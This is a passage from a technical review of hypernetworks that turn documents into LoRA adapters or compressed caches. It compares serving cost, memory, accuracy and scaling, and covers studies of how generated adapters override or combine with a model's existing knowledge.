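| Prompt, no cache | – | 185.2 | – | 5,200 | 50.4 |
| Prompt, cached | 182.1 | 3.7 | 288 | 5,200 | 50.4 |
| SnapKV | 182.6 | 185.9 | 36 | 9,000 | 39.4 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 25.1 | 46.1 | under 0.01 | 8,100 | 32.9 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 282.2 | 3.5 | 40.5 | 8,300 | 13.6 |
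| SHINE | 258.7 | 3.5 | 40.5 | 8,300 | 21.2 |
| CLIK-B | 204.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 8,900 | 26.4 |
| CLIK | 427.0 | 3.5 | 40.5 | 8,300 | 30.0 |

CLIK saves time over an uncached prompt starting with the third question about a document, and CLIK-B starting with the second. These counts exclude the time spent on meta-training.

CLIK takes 245 milliseconds longer to prepare than a cached prompt and saves only 0.2 milliseconds per question, so it would take about 1,200 questions to make up the difference. If the server keeps inactive documents in ordinary memory and loads them onto the GPU for each question, about 45 questions would be enough, because the adapter loads in 0.9 milliseconds and the cache in 6.1.

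A busy server benefits more because it can generate answers faster when it doesn't have to read a large cache for every token. At the throughputs in the table, each answer token takes about 0.07 milliseconds less GPU time with CLIK than with a cached prompt. This saving makes up for the extra preparation time after about 3,400 answer tokens, which is seven answers of 500 tokens or about a hundred of 32. CLIK-B makes up for its preparation time after only about 280. These estimates are rough because they combine timings for single requests with throughput for a full batch.

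These calculations leave out accuracy. The cached prompt has an average F1 of 50.4, compared with 30.0 for CLIK, so an operator who needs correct answers may not save anything by switching to CLIK.

Customers of commercial models can get much of the saving from caching alone. *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (2026) reports that caching cut the bill by 90% on LongBench-v2, a set of questions about long documents. When the provider was already caching part of a 94,000-token prefix, explicit caching saved about 18%. With a 9,000-token prefix, it made no clear difference, probably because automatic caching already provided most of the benefit.

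### Memory, and serving many documents at once

The cache for Qwen3-4B takes up 144 KiB per token, so a CLIK adapter is as large as the cache for 288 tokens. The cache is smaller than the adapter for shorter texts, and about seven times as large for the 2,048-token documents in the table.

The difference in memory use is greatest for very long texts. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, Gemma-2-2B needed more than 12 GB of additional memory to answer a question with a 128,000-token text in its prompt, but less than 50 MB with Doc-to-LoRA. The 50 MB figure probably leaves out the adapter. The test split the text into chunks of about 1,000 tokens, and if each chunk adds a rank-8 adapter, as in the main experiments, the combined adapter takes up about 610 MB. With 8,000-token chunks, it would take up about 77 MB. Both sizes are far below the 12 GB needed with the text in the prompt.

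A long cache also slows every answer. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the peak throughput of Llama-8B on one GPU falls by a factor of 77 when the context grows from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. Generated adapters therefore offer the largest savings on long documents, but they also lose the most accuracy there.

Serving many adapters at once requires special GPU code that applies a different adapter to each request in a batch. Eyuboglu and colleagues count this as a disadvantage of LoRA, since existing servers already manage a separate cache for each user. With such code, CLIK served 32 documents with a peak memory of 13.6 GB, including about 2 GB for the hypernetwork's billion weights, compared with 19.2 GB for cached prompts. CLIK-B needed 12.0 GB. Its requests all use the same A matrices, so the server can do that part of the calculation for the whole batch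 at once.

On a phone, even a much smaller hypernetwork may be too large. Augenstein and colleagues kept theirs small partly by limiting the networks that generate the weights to an internal width of 16.

Storage also adds up. For 1,000 documents of 2,048 tokens, the caches take up about 281 GiB, CLIK adapters 40 GiB and CLIK-B adapters under 3 GiB, while the texts themselves take up less than 10 MiB. For documents that people rarely ask about, keeping only the text and processing it again when needed often uses the fewest resources. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) similarly describes a system that stores caches on disk but recomputes them for short prompts. The system measures in advance the prompt length below which loading a cache would take longer than recomputing it.

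### Retrieval and compressed prompts

Retrieval requires no meta-training, and the model processes only a few passages per question. LLMLingua-2's shortened prompts have 512 tokens and add 46 milliseconds of delay, so retrieved passages of the same length should take about as long, plus the search time. CLIK would make up for its preparation time after about ten questions on one document. Retrieval is therefore a better fit for a large archive where each question concerns a different document. An operator who stored an adapter for every document would still need a search system to choose the right one.

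Compressed prompts are competitive at this document length. LLMLingua-2 scores slightly higher than CLIK (32.9 compared with 30.0) and doesn't need a network trained for the particular base model. SnapKV scores 39.4 but must reprocess the document for each new question, because what it keeps depends on the question.

The closest alternative is a hypernetwork-like system that generates a cache instead of an adapter. *Still* (O'Neill, Sandomirsky et al., 2026) trains a small network for each layer of a frozen base model. Learned queries attend to the document's full cache and produce a much shorter one in a single forward pass. Training minimises the KL divergence from the model with the full cache. The design is very similar to Doc-to-LoRA's, but the added networks have only about 50 million weights in a typical version for Qwen3-4B.

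O'Neill and colleagues tested compression ratios from 8 to 200. On texts of 256,000 tokens, the model answered 40.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly with a cache compressed 100-fold, compared with 55% with the full cache and 22% without the text. The compressed cache kept 57% of the full cache's improvement over no text. No hypernetwork that generates adapters has a comparable result at this length. The base model still has to compute the full cache first, so the method saves computation on later questions but not on the first reading.

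Charakorn and colleagues also had Doc-to-LoRA generate a cache equivalent to 20 prompt tokens instead of an adapter, and repeated the needle test with Qwen3-4B. Accuracy was nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens, compared with about 40,000 for adapters with Gemma-2-2B. The tests used different base models, so it is hard to tell which output is better.

### Cartridges: training a cache for each collection

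A Cartridge is a short key-value cache trained by gradient descent. Eyuboglu and colleagues initialize it with the keys and values of a text's first tokens. The base model then writes questions and answers about different parts of the text, and context distillation uses them to adjust the cache while the model's weights stay frozen.

On texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, Cartridges matched the quality of prompting with 38.6 times less memory and 26.4 times the throughput. Training a Cartridge for one text takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or four GPU-hours. Meta-training a hypernetwork for 1,000 GPU-hours would therefore take as much compute as training Cartridges for 250 such texts, and the hypernetwork would save compute beyond that number if it worked as well. So far, no generated adapter has matched prompting at anything like that length.

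Later results for research papers in QASPER show how large the difference can be. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained one cache per paper for Qwen3-8B. At a twentieth of the original size, the caches provided 93% of the F1 improvement that comes from having the paper in the prompt. SHINE-R, the long-text hypernetwork of Liu and colleagues, provided 21% with the same base model. The two teams used different selections of QASPER questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

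Trained caches can also lose accuracy when heavily compressed. On financial reports full of tables, the model answered 66.8% of questions correctly with the report in its prompt, 62.7% with a cache half the size and 23.0% with one a hundred times smaller. Those reports are an exception to Hardalov and colleagues' claim that accuracy stays within 2 to 6 points of prompting "even at high compression".

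Combining caches is also difficult. Hardalov and colleagues trained separate caches for 20 patient records and tested them on multiple-choice questions with five options. Accuracy was 73.6% when they loaded only the right cache and 26.0% when they loaded all 20. Training the caches together raised these figures to 79.0% and 77.8%. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found that separately trained Cartridges could work together, but they tested only pairs. When Hardalov and colleagues used retrieval to select a few caches, accuracy matched or exceeded that of ordinary retrieval with a quarter to a third of the prompt tokens.

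A hypernetwork might do better if it generated caches, as in *Still*, instead of adapters. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained caches, which they call Cartridges, and LoRA adapters of the same size on a grammar book for a rare language. The caches' translations scored 4.5 points higher on a measure of character overlap.

### Gradient updates at test time

In its simplest form, test-time training requires no meta-training, and the operator can spend more time on important documents. In the SQuAD results that Liu and colleagues cite, training on the passages alone raised the score only from 32.7 to 36.0. Adding synthetic training material brought it to 50.6, and material written by the much stronger GPT-4.1 brought it to 59.4. Most of the benefit therefore came from material that someone has to generate for each new set of documents.

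Writing that material also takes time. In Charakorn and colleagues' SQuAD experiments, training on only the test question took 9 seconds, while writing 20 questions and training on them took 129 seconds. If people ask 10,000 questions about a document, even 465 seconds of distillation adds less than 0.05 seconds per question. The hypernetwork has the advantage when there are many documents and each gets only a few questions.

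### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the quality lost by using the hypernetwork's answer instead of optimising an adapter for the single case. For a conditioning input c, it is

gap(c) = L(H(c); c) − min L(Δ; c)

where L measures the error on questions about c, and the minimum is over all adapters Δ of the same form. Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, but the distilled adapters of Charakorn and colleagues give a rough idea of it. The table shows how far Doc-to-LoRA's relative scores fall below theirs. The generated questions number 100 per passage for SQuAD and 25 per document for the other datasets.

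| Dataset | Generated adapter | Gap to training on the test question | Gap to training on generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (100 examples) | 0.87 | 0.12 | −0.22 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.86 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| MultiFieldQA | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| QASPER | 0.53 | 0.41 | −0.05 |

The gap to training on the test question is probably larger than the true gap, because an adapter that only has to answer one question is easier to train than one that must handle any question. The gap to training on generated questions is smaller than the true gap. Its negative values mean that distillation stopped well short of the best possible adapter, since a fully optimised adapter can't be worse than a generated one. The true gap lies between the two, and that range is wide for MultiFieldQA and QASPER.

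Comparing hypernetworks with longer fine-tuning gives a more useful estimate of the performance gap. On MS MARCO passages, Liu and colleagues' most thorough fine-tuning beat SHINE by 2.9 F1 points, so the gap is at least that large. For task descriptions, Text-to-LoRA scored 1.9 points below adapters trained on each benchmark in the original results and 3.9 points below in the re-run. Many users would accept gaps of this size to get an adapter in under a second.

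Charakorn and colleagues suggest starting from the generated adapter and improving it by distillation. An operator could then generate an adapter for every document and further train only the ones people use most.

### Replacing the base model

Each new base model requires a new meta-training run, so a firm has to process enough documents to break even before it replaces the current model. A firm that replaces its model every six months would need about 42 new documents a day to reach 7,700. At CLIK's training cost, it would need more than 1,600 a day.

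The firm must also keep the original texts, because adapters made for the old model won't work on the new one. Regenerating 7,700 adapters would take less than half an hour on one GPU once the new hypernetwork is ready. With Cartridges or ordinary adapters, the firm has no hypernetwork to retrain, but it needs a separate training run for every document it still uses. Prompts and retrieval collections carry over to a new model with little work, and the firm benefits immediately if that model is better at reading long texts.

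## Do hypernetworks generalise beyond their training data, and improve with scale?

Hypernetworks generally work on new inputs that resemble their training data, but usually need further training to handle a different kind of input. Larger systems mostly do better, although the biggest gains in the main scaling study come from using a larger base model, which would probably improve results without a hypernetwork too.

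Claims about generalisation and scale need separate evidence. A hypernetwork that can process an unseen encyclopedia passage may still fail on a set of instructions, and success with a small base model doesn't show how well the method would work with one a hundred times the size.

### New inputs of a familiar kind

Text-to-LoRA scores higher on unseen tasks when it is trained on more tasks, according to the conference poster by Charakorn and colleagues. This may be because a new description is then more likely to be close to a familiar one. But more tasks can also improve an ordinary adapter, and the single adapter trained on all 479 tasks achieved most of Text-to-LoRA's gain without any descriptions. Training shared adapters on the same smaller sets of tasks would separate the two effects. If Text-to-LoRA's lead over these adapters grew with the number of tasks, the hypernetwork would be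 getting better at using descriptions.

Doc-to-LoRA's training data included questions from SQuAD, DROP and ROPES, and it was tested on new passages from the same datasets. Leaving all question-answering data out of training lowered its score only on DROP. Charakorn and colleagues found that even without that data, it outscored context distillation with 20 generated questions on all three datasets. The margin was smallest on DROP, at 0.574 to 0.504.

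Liu and colleagues tested how much SHINE depends on the amount of question-answering data. In one version they halved the data with several questions per passage, and in another they halved the data with one question per passage. The full system averaged an F1 of 47.5 over nine tests, compared with 45.8 and 45.7 for the reduced versions, so doubling either kind of data added less than two points. The difference was larger for SQuAD contexts of 2,000 tokens, where the full system scored 37.5 and the reduced versions 33.8 and 34.6.

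### Do weight generators copy their training data?

Research on networks that learn from collections of finished weights gives some reason to doubt that hypernetworks generalise beyond their training data. Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative Modeling of Weights: Generalization or Memorization?* that several such networks largely reproduce the checkpoints (saved sets of weights) they were trained on. Good test scores can hide this, because a copy of a good checkpoint also scores well.

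Copying is a direct concern for reconstruction training, where the targets are stored adapters. *LoRAGen* notes that earlier diffusion-based generators struggle to produce good adapters across different datasets and model architectures. But copying isn't inevitable, since the generator in *Drag-and-Drop LLMs* learned from stored adapters and produced ones that did better on unseen datasets.

The finding applies less directly to end-to-end training, because the hypernetwork never receives finished adapters to copy and its loss depends only on the adapted model's answers. The resulting adapters also look different from fine-tuned ones. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned adapters for different documents were nearly orthogonal, with almost no direction in common. Adapters from Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE were more alike across documents, and each concentrated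 more of its change in a few directions.

This similarity suggests that a hypernetwork could also fail to generalise by generating almost the same adapter for every input. Earlier results suggest that generated adapters have a lot in common. Most entries in a CLIK adapter hardly depend on the document, and Text-to-LoRA generates reasonable adapters even from random descriptions. Every document adapter has to make the model answer without the text, so a large common part isn't necessarily a fault if the rest of the adapter carries new information. CLIK's results with altered passages show that it can, because a memorised adapter could hardly have supplied the invented facts.

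### New kinds of input

The swapped test that Charakorn and colleagues used to compare training losses also tests how Doc-to-LoRA handles unfamiliar input. Its hypernetwork was trained only on passages, but in this test it turns a SQuAD question into an adapter, while the base model has only the passage in its prompt. The table gives the results for the finished system.

| Setup | Recall | Precision |
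|---|---|---|
| Question and passage in the prompt | 0.886 | 0.876 |
| Passage in the adapter, question in the prompt | 0.740 | 0.720 |
| Question in the adapter, passage in the prompt | 0.587 | 0.044 |
| Question in the prompt, no passage | 0.185 | 0.205 |

The team finds the swapped result encouraging because its recall is far above the 0.185 for a model without the passage. But a model given the passage and no question could also get a high recall by repeating much of the passage, and copying all of it would give a recall of about 1. The precision of 0.044 means that only about one word in 23 matched the reference answer, so long answers probably account for part of the recall. A fairer baseline would be the unadapted model with the passage and no question. Longer answers could also partly explain the KL version's higher recall in the comparison of training losses on this test.

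The paper's examples are better evidence that the adapter retains some information from the question. One passage about American football mentions several teams and games. When the adapter was generated from a question about which team the Panthers defeated, the model wrote, "The Panthers defeated the Cardinals." Another question asked what veterans of the war in Afghanistan brought home besides their prestige. The passage lists experience, ideology and weapons, but the model named only experience and weapons, then wrote that the text had no information about ideology. These few examples show that an adapter can retain information from a question, but not how often it does.

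The earlier experiment with photographs is a clearer success, but the hypernetwork's input may have been more familiar than it seems, because it came from a model trained on both images and text.

Hypernetworks trained on ordinary documents have needed further training to handle agent instructions. In *vSFT*, Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork had a success rate close to zero on agent tasks until it was trained further. *Parametric Skills* (2026), which also turns written skills into adapters, starts with SHINE's general pretraining and adds three training stages. In the first, the hypernetwork learns to generate adapters that let the model reproduce the skill texts.

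### A scaling study with facts from Wikidata

In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) measured how performance changes with the size of the hypernetwork and the base model. A program generated their questions from chains of one to four linked facts in Wikidata5M, a database of about 22 million facts such as "the capital of Germany is Berlin". One question, which takes three facts to answer, is where the head of government of Marie Curie's country of citizenship was born. The training set has 1.25 million questions.

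The hypernetwork is a transformer that starts from random weights. It reads a set of facts, averages the token vectors into one vector, and uses plain output heads to generate a rank-4 adapter for the second half of the base model's layers. It is trained end to end on the next-token loss for the answers. The base models are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

The paper's abstract describes a fixed adapter for a whole corpus of facts, which the model would use to answer questions without access to the corpus. But the method section describes a separate set of four facts for each question, with one from the chain behind the question and three chosen at random. This difference matters because the facts behind the test questions don't appear in the training data. If the hypernetwork also receives a relevant fact during testing, it has information that the fine-tuned models in the comparison may lack.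 If there were equal numbers of questions for each chain length, that fact would contain the answer about 52% of the time.

Dhankhar and colleagues fit each set of results with a power law:

loss = a·xᵇ

Here x is the quantity that varies, such as the hypernetwork's width, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as x grows, and each doubling of x multiplies the loss by 2ᵇ. For example, an exponent of −0.096 means the loss falls by 6.4% per doubling. The last column of the table covers reworded questions from subject areas left out of training.

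| What increases | Range | Exponent, familiar subjects | Fall in loss per doubling, familiar subjects | Fall in loss per doubling, new subjects, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork width | 64 to 1,024 | −0.096 | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Hypernetwork depth | 1 to 16 layers | −0.088 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Facts per question | 2 to 52 | −0.080 | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Base model, with hypernetwork | 0.5 to 14 billion weights | −0.226 | 14.5% | 7.1% |
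| Base model, with LoRA fine-tuning | 0.5 to 14 billion weights | −0.250 | 15.9% | 5.6% |
| Base model, with full fine-tuning | 0.5 to 7 billion weights | −0.249 | 15.9% | 4.7% |

Enlarging the base model lowers the loss most. On the fitted curve, the loss falls from about 0.78 with 0.5 billion weights to 0.37 with 14 billion. Increasing the hypernetwork's width from 64 to 1,024, which takes its size from about 0.17 billion to 2.5 billion weights, lowers the loss only from about 0.68 to 0.52. If that trend continued, halving the loss would take a hypernetwork about 1,400 times as wide.

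Much of the base model's effect may not be specific to hypernetworks. Larger models tend to know more facts and combine them better, and fine-tuned models improve with size at a similar rate. The hypernetwork also grows with the base model, from 0.31 to 2.8 billion weights, because it generates larger adapters. This growth probably matters less, since a similar increase from widening the hypernetwork would lower the loss by about 20%, whereas the loss here fell by more than 50%.

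Dhankhar and colleagues conclude that width and depth help about equally, but in this design adding width takes much more compute. Nearly all the weights are in the output heads, so going from 1 to 16 layers adds less than 2% to the hypernetwork's size and to the training compute per question. The extra layers still lower the loss by about 22%. Increasing the width 16-fold has about the same benefit but takes 7.4 times as much compute.

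The result for the number of facts is harder to explain. The additional facts are random, so they should make the relevant fact harder to find. The paper suggests that more context helps the hypernetwork identify the relevant fact, but going from 2 to 52 facts also multiplies the training compute per question by 13.7.

### How far does the scaling law reach?

The new subjects in the study are philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering. On questions reworded by GPT-4.1 and on multiple-choice questions, the hypernetwork's loss fell faster as the base model grew than the loss from either kind of fine-tuning. On questions with the original wording, the hypernetwork and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same rate, with exponents of −0.184 and −0.183.

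The paper treats the faster improvement with size as a major advantage of hypernetworks, but a method can improve faster and still have a higher loss. On familiar subjects with a 7-billion-weight base model, the fitted curves give a loss of about 0.43 for the hypernetwork, compared with 0.38 for LoRA and 0.32 for full fine-tuning. A relevant fact in the hypernetwork's input could explain some of its advantage on new subjects. These subjects also aren't an especially hard test, because the base model was already better at them than at the average training subject.

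A plain power law predicts that the loss will keep falling towards zero, but each curve is based on only four to six sizes, which is too few to rule out a floor. When the team varied the rank of ordinary LoRA adapters, the loss on familiar subjects levelled off, and they had to add a floor of 0.537 to fit the results. The smallest base model also did noticeably worse than its curve predicts.

The study's exponents may not apply to SHINE or CLIK, because it covers only one hypernetwork design, which passes all the facts through a single vector. It varies the number of facts per question but not the number of training questions, so it doesn't show how much more data a larger hypernetwork would need.

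### Larger adapters and larger document hypernetworks

Doubling the rank of Doc-to-LoRA's adapters from 8 to 16 raised the relative score on SQuAD from 0.814 to 0.896, which closed 44% of the gap to prompting. The score also rose on DROP, from 0.655 to 0.711, but fell slightly on ROPES, from 0.906 to 0.895.

The extra space in the adapter may not be the main reason, because Doc-to-LoRA has one learned query per rank, so the rank-16 version also extracts sixteen vectors from the passage instead of eight. The earlier distillation results show that a rank-8 adapter has room for the answer to almost any single SQuAD question. An adapter may need more space to answer many different questions about the same passage, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more space from the effect of more vectors.

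Liu and colleagues compared several sizes of SHINE after 40% of pretraining. The table shows how each change affected perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. The small transformer had four layers in every row but the first.

| What increased | What stayed the same | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, from 4 to 6 layers | Both ranks at 4 | 1.88 | 1.79 |
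| Both ranks, from 4 to 8 | – | 1.88 | 1.63 |
| Meta LoRA, from rank 4 to 128 | Generated adapter at rank 4 | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| Meta LoRA, from rank 8 to 32 | Generated adapter at rank 8 | 1.63 | 1.57 |
| Meta LoRA, from rank 32 to 128 | Generated adapter at rank 8 | 1.57 | 1.32 |
| Generated adapter, from rank 4 to 8 | Meta LoRA at rank 128 | 1.50 | 1.32 |

Every increase improved SHINE's results. With the Meta LoRA at rank 128, doubling the rank of the generated adapter raised the typical probability of the correct next token from 67% to 76%. In SHINE, too, doubling this rank not only enlarges the adapter but also doubles the number of memory tokens, from 74 to 148. SHINE also improved with larger base models when its other settings stayed the same.

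Liu and colleagues see no sign that SHINE is reaching a limit. But their evidence comes from partway through pretraining, and better text prediction doesn't guarantee better answers to questions. Increasing size alone can also achieve very little, as the CLIK team found when it enlarged Doc-to-LoRA.

### The largest base model so far

The largest base model with published results appears to be the 284-billion-weight model in *Internalizer*. It is about 20 times the size of the largest model in the scaling study, which leaves models of 70 billion weights and above as an open question. *Internalizer* shows that a hypernetwork can generate adapters for a model this large, but a result at one size can't confirm that the power law continues. Most other systems use base models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

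Hypernetworks need not become too large to use with large base models. Doubling a weight matrix's height and width quadruples its number of entries, but only doubles the number in a LoRA adapter of the same rank. In the scaling study, the hypernetwork was 62% as large as the smallest base model and only 20% as large as the largest. But a larger base model may also be better at using a long prompt, so generated adapters would have to improve too to remain competitive with prompting.

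## How do generated weights interact with what the model already knows?

A generated adapter can easily supply a fact that the base model doesn't know, but it is much less reliable at replacing a fact the model knows well. Adapted models are also poor at combining facts from the adapter with facts from pretraining, and an adapter can cause wrong answers to questions unrelated to the document it was generated from. Ordinary reading tests mostly miss these problems because their questions are about the document, and the document rarely contradicts what the model has learned.

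### The override condition

Suppose a document states that the capital of France has moved to Lyon, and a user asks the adapted model what the capital is. An override succeeds if the model answers "Lyon" instead of "Paris". *The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) explains whether an override succeeds by comparing the two answers' logits, or raw scores.

Let ℓ(y) be the base model's logit for answer y, and let δ(y) be the amount by which the adapter changes it. The adapted model prefers the document's answer when

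ℓ(Lyon) + δ(Lyon) > ℓ(Paris) + δ(Paris)

Moving the adapter's terms to the left and the base model's to the right gives

δ(Lyon) − δ(Paris) > ℓ(Paris) − ℓ(Lyon)

The adapter margin measures how strongly the adapter pushes the model towards the document's answer, and the pretrained margin measures how strongly the base model favors its old answer. The adapter can override the old answer only if the adapter margin is larger.

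For example, suppose the base model's logits are 12 for Paris and 8 for Lyon, a pretrained margin of 4. The adapter raises Lyon by 2 and lowers Paris by 1, an adapter margin of 3. The new logits are 11 for Paris and 10 for Lyon, so the model still answers "Paris", even though both logits moved in the right direction. If the adapter's effect were 1.75 times as strong, its margin would be 5.25. The logits would then be 10.25 for Paris and 11.5 for Lyon, and the model would answer "Lyon". In a real model, the adapter's effect passes through many non-linear layers, so multiplying its weights by 1.75 only roughly multiplies the margin by 1.75.

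Cheng and colleagues expect the most familiar facts to be the hardest to replace, because the pretrained margin should grow with how often a fact appeared in the pretraining text. The hypernetwork was trained on documents that seldom contradict the base model, so it never learned to generate stronger adapters for better-known facts.

### KID-Bench and boosting

To test this, the team wrote KID-Bench, a set of 489 questions about short invented documents. 245 questions concern new facts about fictional people, companies and treaties, and 50 require the model to combine a new fact with an old one. The other 194 concern facts that conflict with what the model already knows, at three levels. A light conflict puts the 2028 Olympics in Berlin, a medium one gives the speed of light as 250,000 km/s, and a deep one changes the capital of France. A reply counts as correct if its first 64 tokens contain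 the document's answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Doc-to-LoRA with Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | New facts | Light conflicts | Medium conflicts | Deep conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated adapter | 96.7 | 57.8 | 55.7 | 46.4 |
| With selective boosting | 95.5 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 60.9 |
| With conflict-aware boosting | 97.1 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 71.0 |
| Document in the prompt | 97.6 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 63.8 |

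Both kinds of boosting change the finished adapter and need no training. Selective boosting measures the size of A and B in each layer, picks the quarter of layers where their product is largest, and multiplies A by 1.75 in those layers. Conflict-aware boosting first asks the base model the question without the adapter. If the reply contains a phrase such as "I don't know", the method leaves the adapter unchanged. Otherwise it doubles A in the top third of layers.

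The conflict check contributes less than the name suggests, because it triggers the boost on almost every question, including questions about new facts. Most of the advantage over selective boosting probably comes from the larger factor. Doubling A in the top quarter of layers for every question already gives 68.1% on deep conflicts.

The choice of layers matters more. On 30 deep conflicts, the unboosted adapter succeeded 23% of the time. Boosting the top quarter of layers raised this to 43%, and boosting a random quarter raised it to 31%, but boosting the bottom quarter made no difference. The paper's evidence on the harm from boosting every layer is less clear. In one test on SQuAD, doubling A in every layer lowered F1 by at most about 4 points, while in another it lowered F1 from 73.0 to 21.7.

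### Is it really a matter of strength?

The decline from light to deep conflicts is weak evidence for the account. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at 45.6% to 69.1% for light conflicts and 35.1% to 58.0% for deep ones. The levels were also assigned by judgement.

A better test sorts the 194 conflicts by the probability that the base model gives to the true answer. On Gemma, the unboosted adapter succeeded on 68% of the quarter with the weakest prior knowledge and only 16% of the quarter with the strongest. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The repeat on Mistral-7B is less convincing. Success rates were 55%, 59% and 58% in the first three groups and 19% in the last, which contains only 16 questions. The whole effect on Mistral therefore depends on three successes in that group, where the rate in the other groups would have given about nine.

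Cheng and colleagues calculated both margins for each conflict and found that the override condition agreed with the model's preference in all 194 cases. They call this their strongest test, but it doesn't really test the condition, because they calculated the adapter margin from the adapted model's own logits. That makes the condition a rearrangement of the first inequality above, so it would agree with the model's preference for any adapter, including a random one.

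The paper's abstract describes the adapter margin as roughly constant across documents, but its standard deviation was 1.61 times its mean. If the margins followed a normal distribution, about a quarter of them would be negative. A negative margin means that the adapter pushes towards the old answer, which boosting can't fix. This fits the results for larger boosts, where success on deep conflicts reached 76.8% on Gemma with a factor of 3 and peaked at 76.8% on Mistral with a factor of 2.5. Insufficient strength seems to explain many of the failures, but not all of them.

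The results for Qwen3-4B provide some further support. Its adapters were only about a quarter as large as Gemma's, by the measure used to choose layers, and they succeeded on only 35.6% of conflicts. A boost of 3 raised this to 74.7% and lowered the score on new facts by 2 points.

How often overrides fail depends heavily on which facts are being overridden. The unboosted adapter succeeded on 92.8% of 500 questions from CounterFact, an established model-editing test set of false statements. It succeeded on only 42.5% of 40 questions that the team wrote in the same style about famous people and discoveries. Correcting several facts at once is harder still. When the team joined three deep conflicts into one document, the unboosted adapter succeeded on 3 of 18 facts and conflict-aware boosting succeeded on 8.

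### Would a prompt do better?

In the KID-Bench table, boosted adapters beat the prompt on medium and deep conflicts, but this reflects Gemma's behavior more than the adapters' strength. Gemma often kept its old answer even with the contradicting document in its prompt. Adding an instruction to trust the document raised its score on these conflicts from 63.8% to 99.2%, compared with 76.9% for conflict-aware boosting. Mistral followed the document in 98.3% of 60 conflicts without any special instruction.

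An operator can put that instruction in every prompt, though Cheng and colleagues object that someone then has to know that a conflict exists. A general instruction to prefer the supplied document would often be enough, but it would be a bad idea if the document came from an untrusted source.

Gemma's tendency to keep its old answers also affects training. Doc-to-LoRA learns to imitate the base model with the document in its prompt, so on Gemma even a perfect imitation would fail on more than a third of these conflicts. That can't be the main cause of the problem, because Mistral's adapters fail on almost half the deep conflicts, although Mistral hardly ever fails when the document is in its prompt. The team proposes including conflicts in the hypernetwork's training data. With context distillation, the teacher's prompt would probably also need an instruction to follow the document, or the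 hypernetwork would learn to reproduce Gemma's old answers.

### When the prompt disagrees as well

A deployed model may have an adapter generated from one document while its prompt contains another. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, tested what happens when the two contradict each other and the model's memory. They used SHINE with Qwen3-8B and built a benchmark, TRCBench, from 3,268 facts that the base model knows. For each fact, they put one false statement in the prompt and a different one in the adapter. For example, the model has learned that IBM develops Parallel Sysplex, but the prompt names Apple and the adapter names Microsoft.

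The model gave the prompt's answer in 57.1% of cases, the adapter's in 27.2% and its own in 8.75%. The rest matched none of the three. The model gave its own answer mostly when the base model had assigned that answer a very high probability. This probability averaged 0.962 in those cases, compared with 0.885 when the model gave the adapter's answer and 0.842 when it gave the prompt's. This supports the link between prior strength and failed overrides, using a different hypernetwork and far more questions than KID-Bench.

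To test whether the prompt's statements were simply more believable, the team swapped the two false statements and ran the test again. Of the cases where the model had followed the prompt, it did so again in 70.7%, now giving the other false answer. In 21.9%, it repeated its earlier answer, which was now in the adapter. So a statement's location matters more than its content. An operator who corrects a fact with an adapter should therefore keep old versions of the fact from reaching the prompt, for example through a search system.

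Zheng and colleagues could also change whether the model followed the adapter or the prompt. They measured how each one shifts the model's internal state just before it answers, and averaged the shifts over 1,000 cases. Adding the adapter's average shift to the internal state made the adapter's answer more likely in 100 new cases, and the prompt's average shift did the same for the prompt's answer. Most of the effect came from the part of the shift at right angles to the original state. This suggests that an adapter adds a new signal in favour of its answer and does little to weaken the old one.

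### Combining a new fact with an old one

One question in MHRBench, the second benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, asks for the name of the dossier about Cuba's capital. The adapter is generated from a text saying that the Pruthglyth Dossier is about Havana, so the model has to combine this with its existing knowledge that Havana is the capital of Cuba. SHINE's model answered "Havana" instead of naming the dossier.

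Each two-step question in MHRBench needs two facts from different places. Facts from memory are real ones that Qwen3-8B can recall, while facts in the prompt or adapter involve invented names, so no fact contradicts another. The table shows how often the final answer was correct. The last column averages the results for two questions in a control test.

| Source of first fact | Source of second fact | Correct (%) | Correct with two chains (%) |
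|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Prompt | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| Prompt | Memory | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| Memory | Adapter | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Adapter | Memory | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96.4 | 1.7 |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55.3 | 14.7 |

The model is good at combining a fact from memory with a fact from the prompt, in either order, but it almost never combines a fact from memory with one from the adapter. The control shows that its apparently strong performance when the adapter holds the first fact and the prompt holds the second is misleading.

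For example, the model might be asked who runs the archive that holds the Sorngliev Ledger. The adapter contains the fact that the ledger is in the Shasblier Archive, and the prompt names that archive's chief archivist. Since the prompt mentions only one archivist, the model can give the right name without using the adapter. The control adds a second manuscript, held in a different archive with a different chief archivist. The prompt then names two archivists, and the model needs the adapter to choose between them.

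Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 1.5% for questions about the first chain and 1.9% for questions about the second. A model that ignored the adapter and picked one of the two archivists at random would be right half the time, so the second chain must have caused another problem. About 88% of the answers matched none of the names in either chain. The control therefore shows that the 96.4% is not evidence that the model combines facts, but it also makes the model look worse than it is, because part of the drop comes from whatever produced those unmatched answers.

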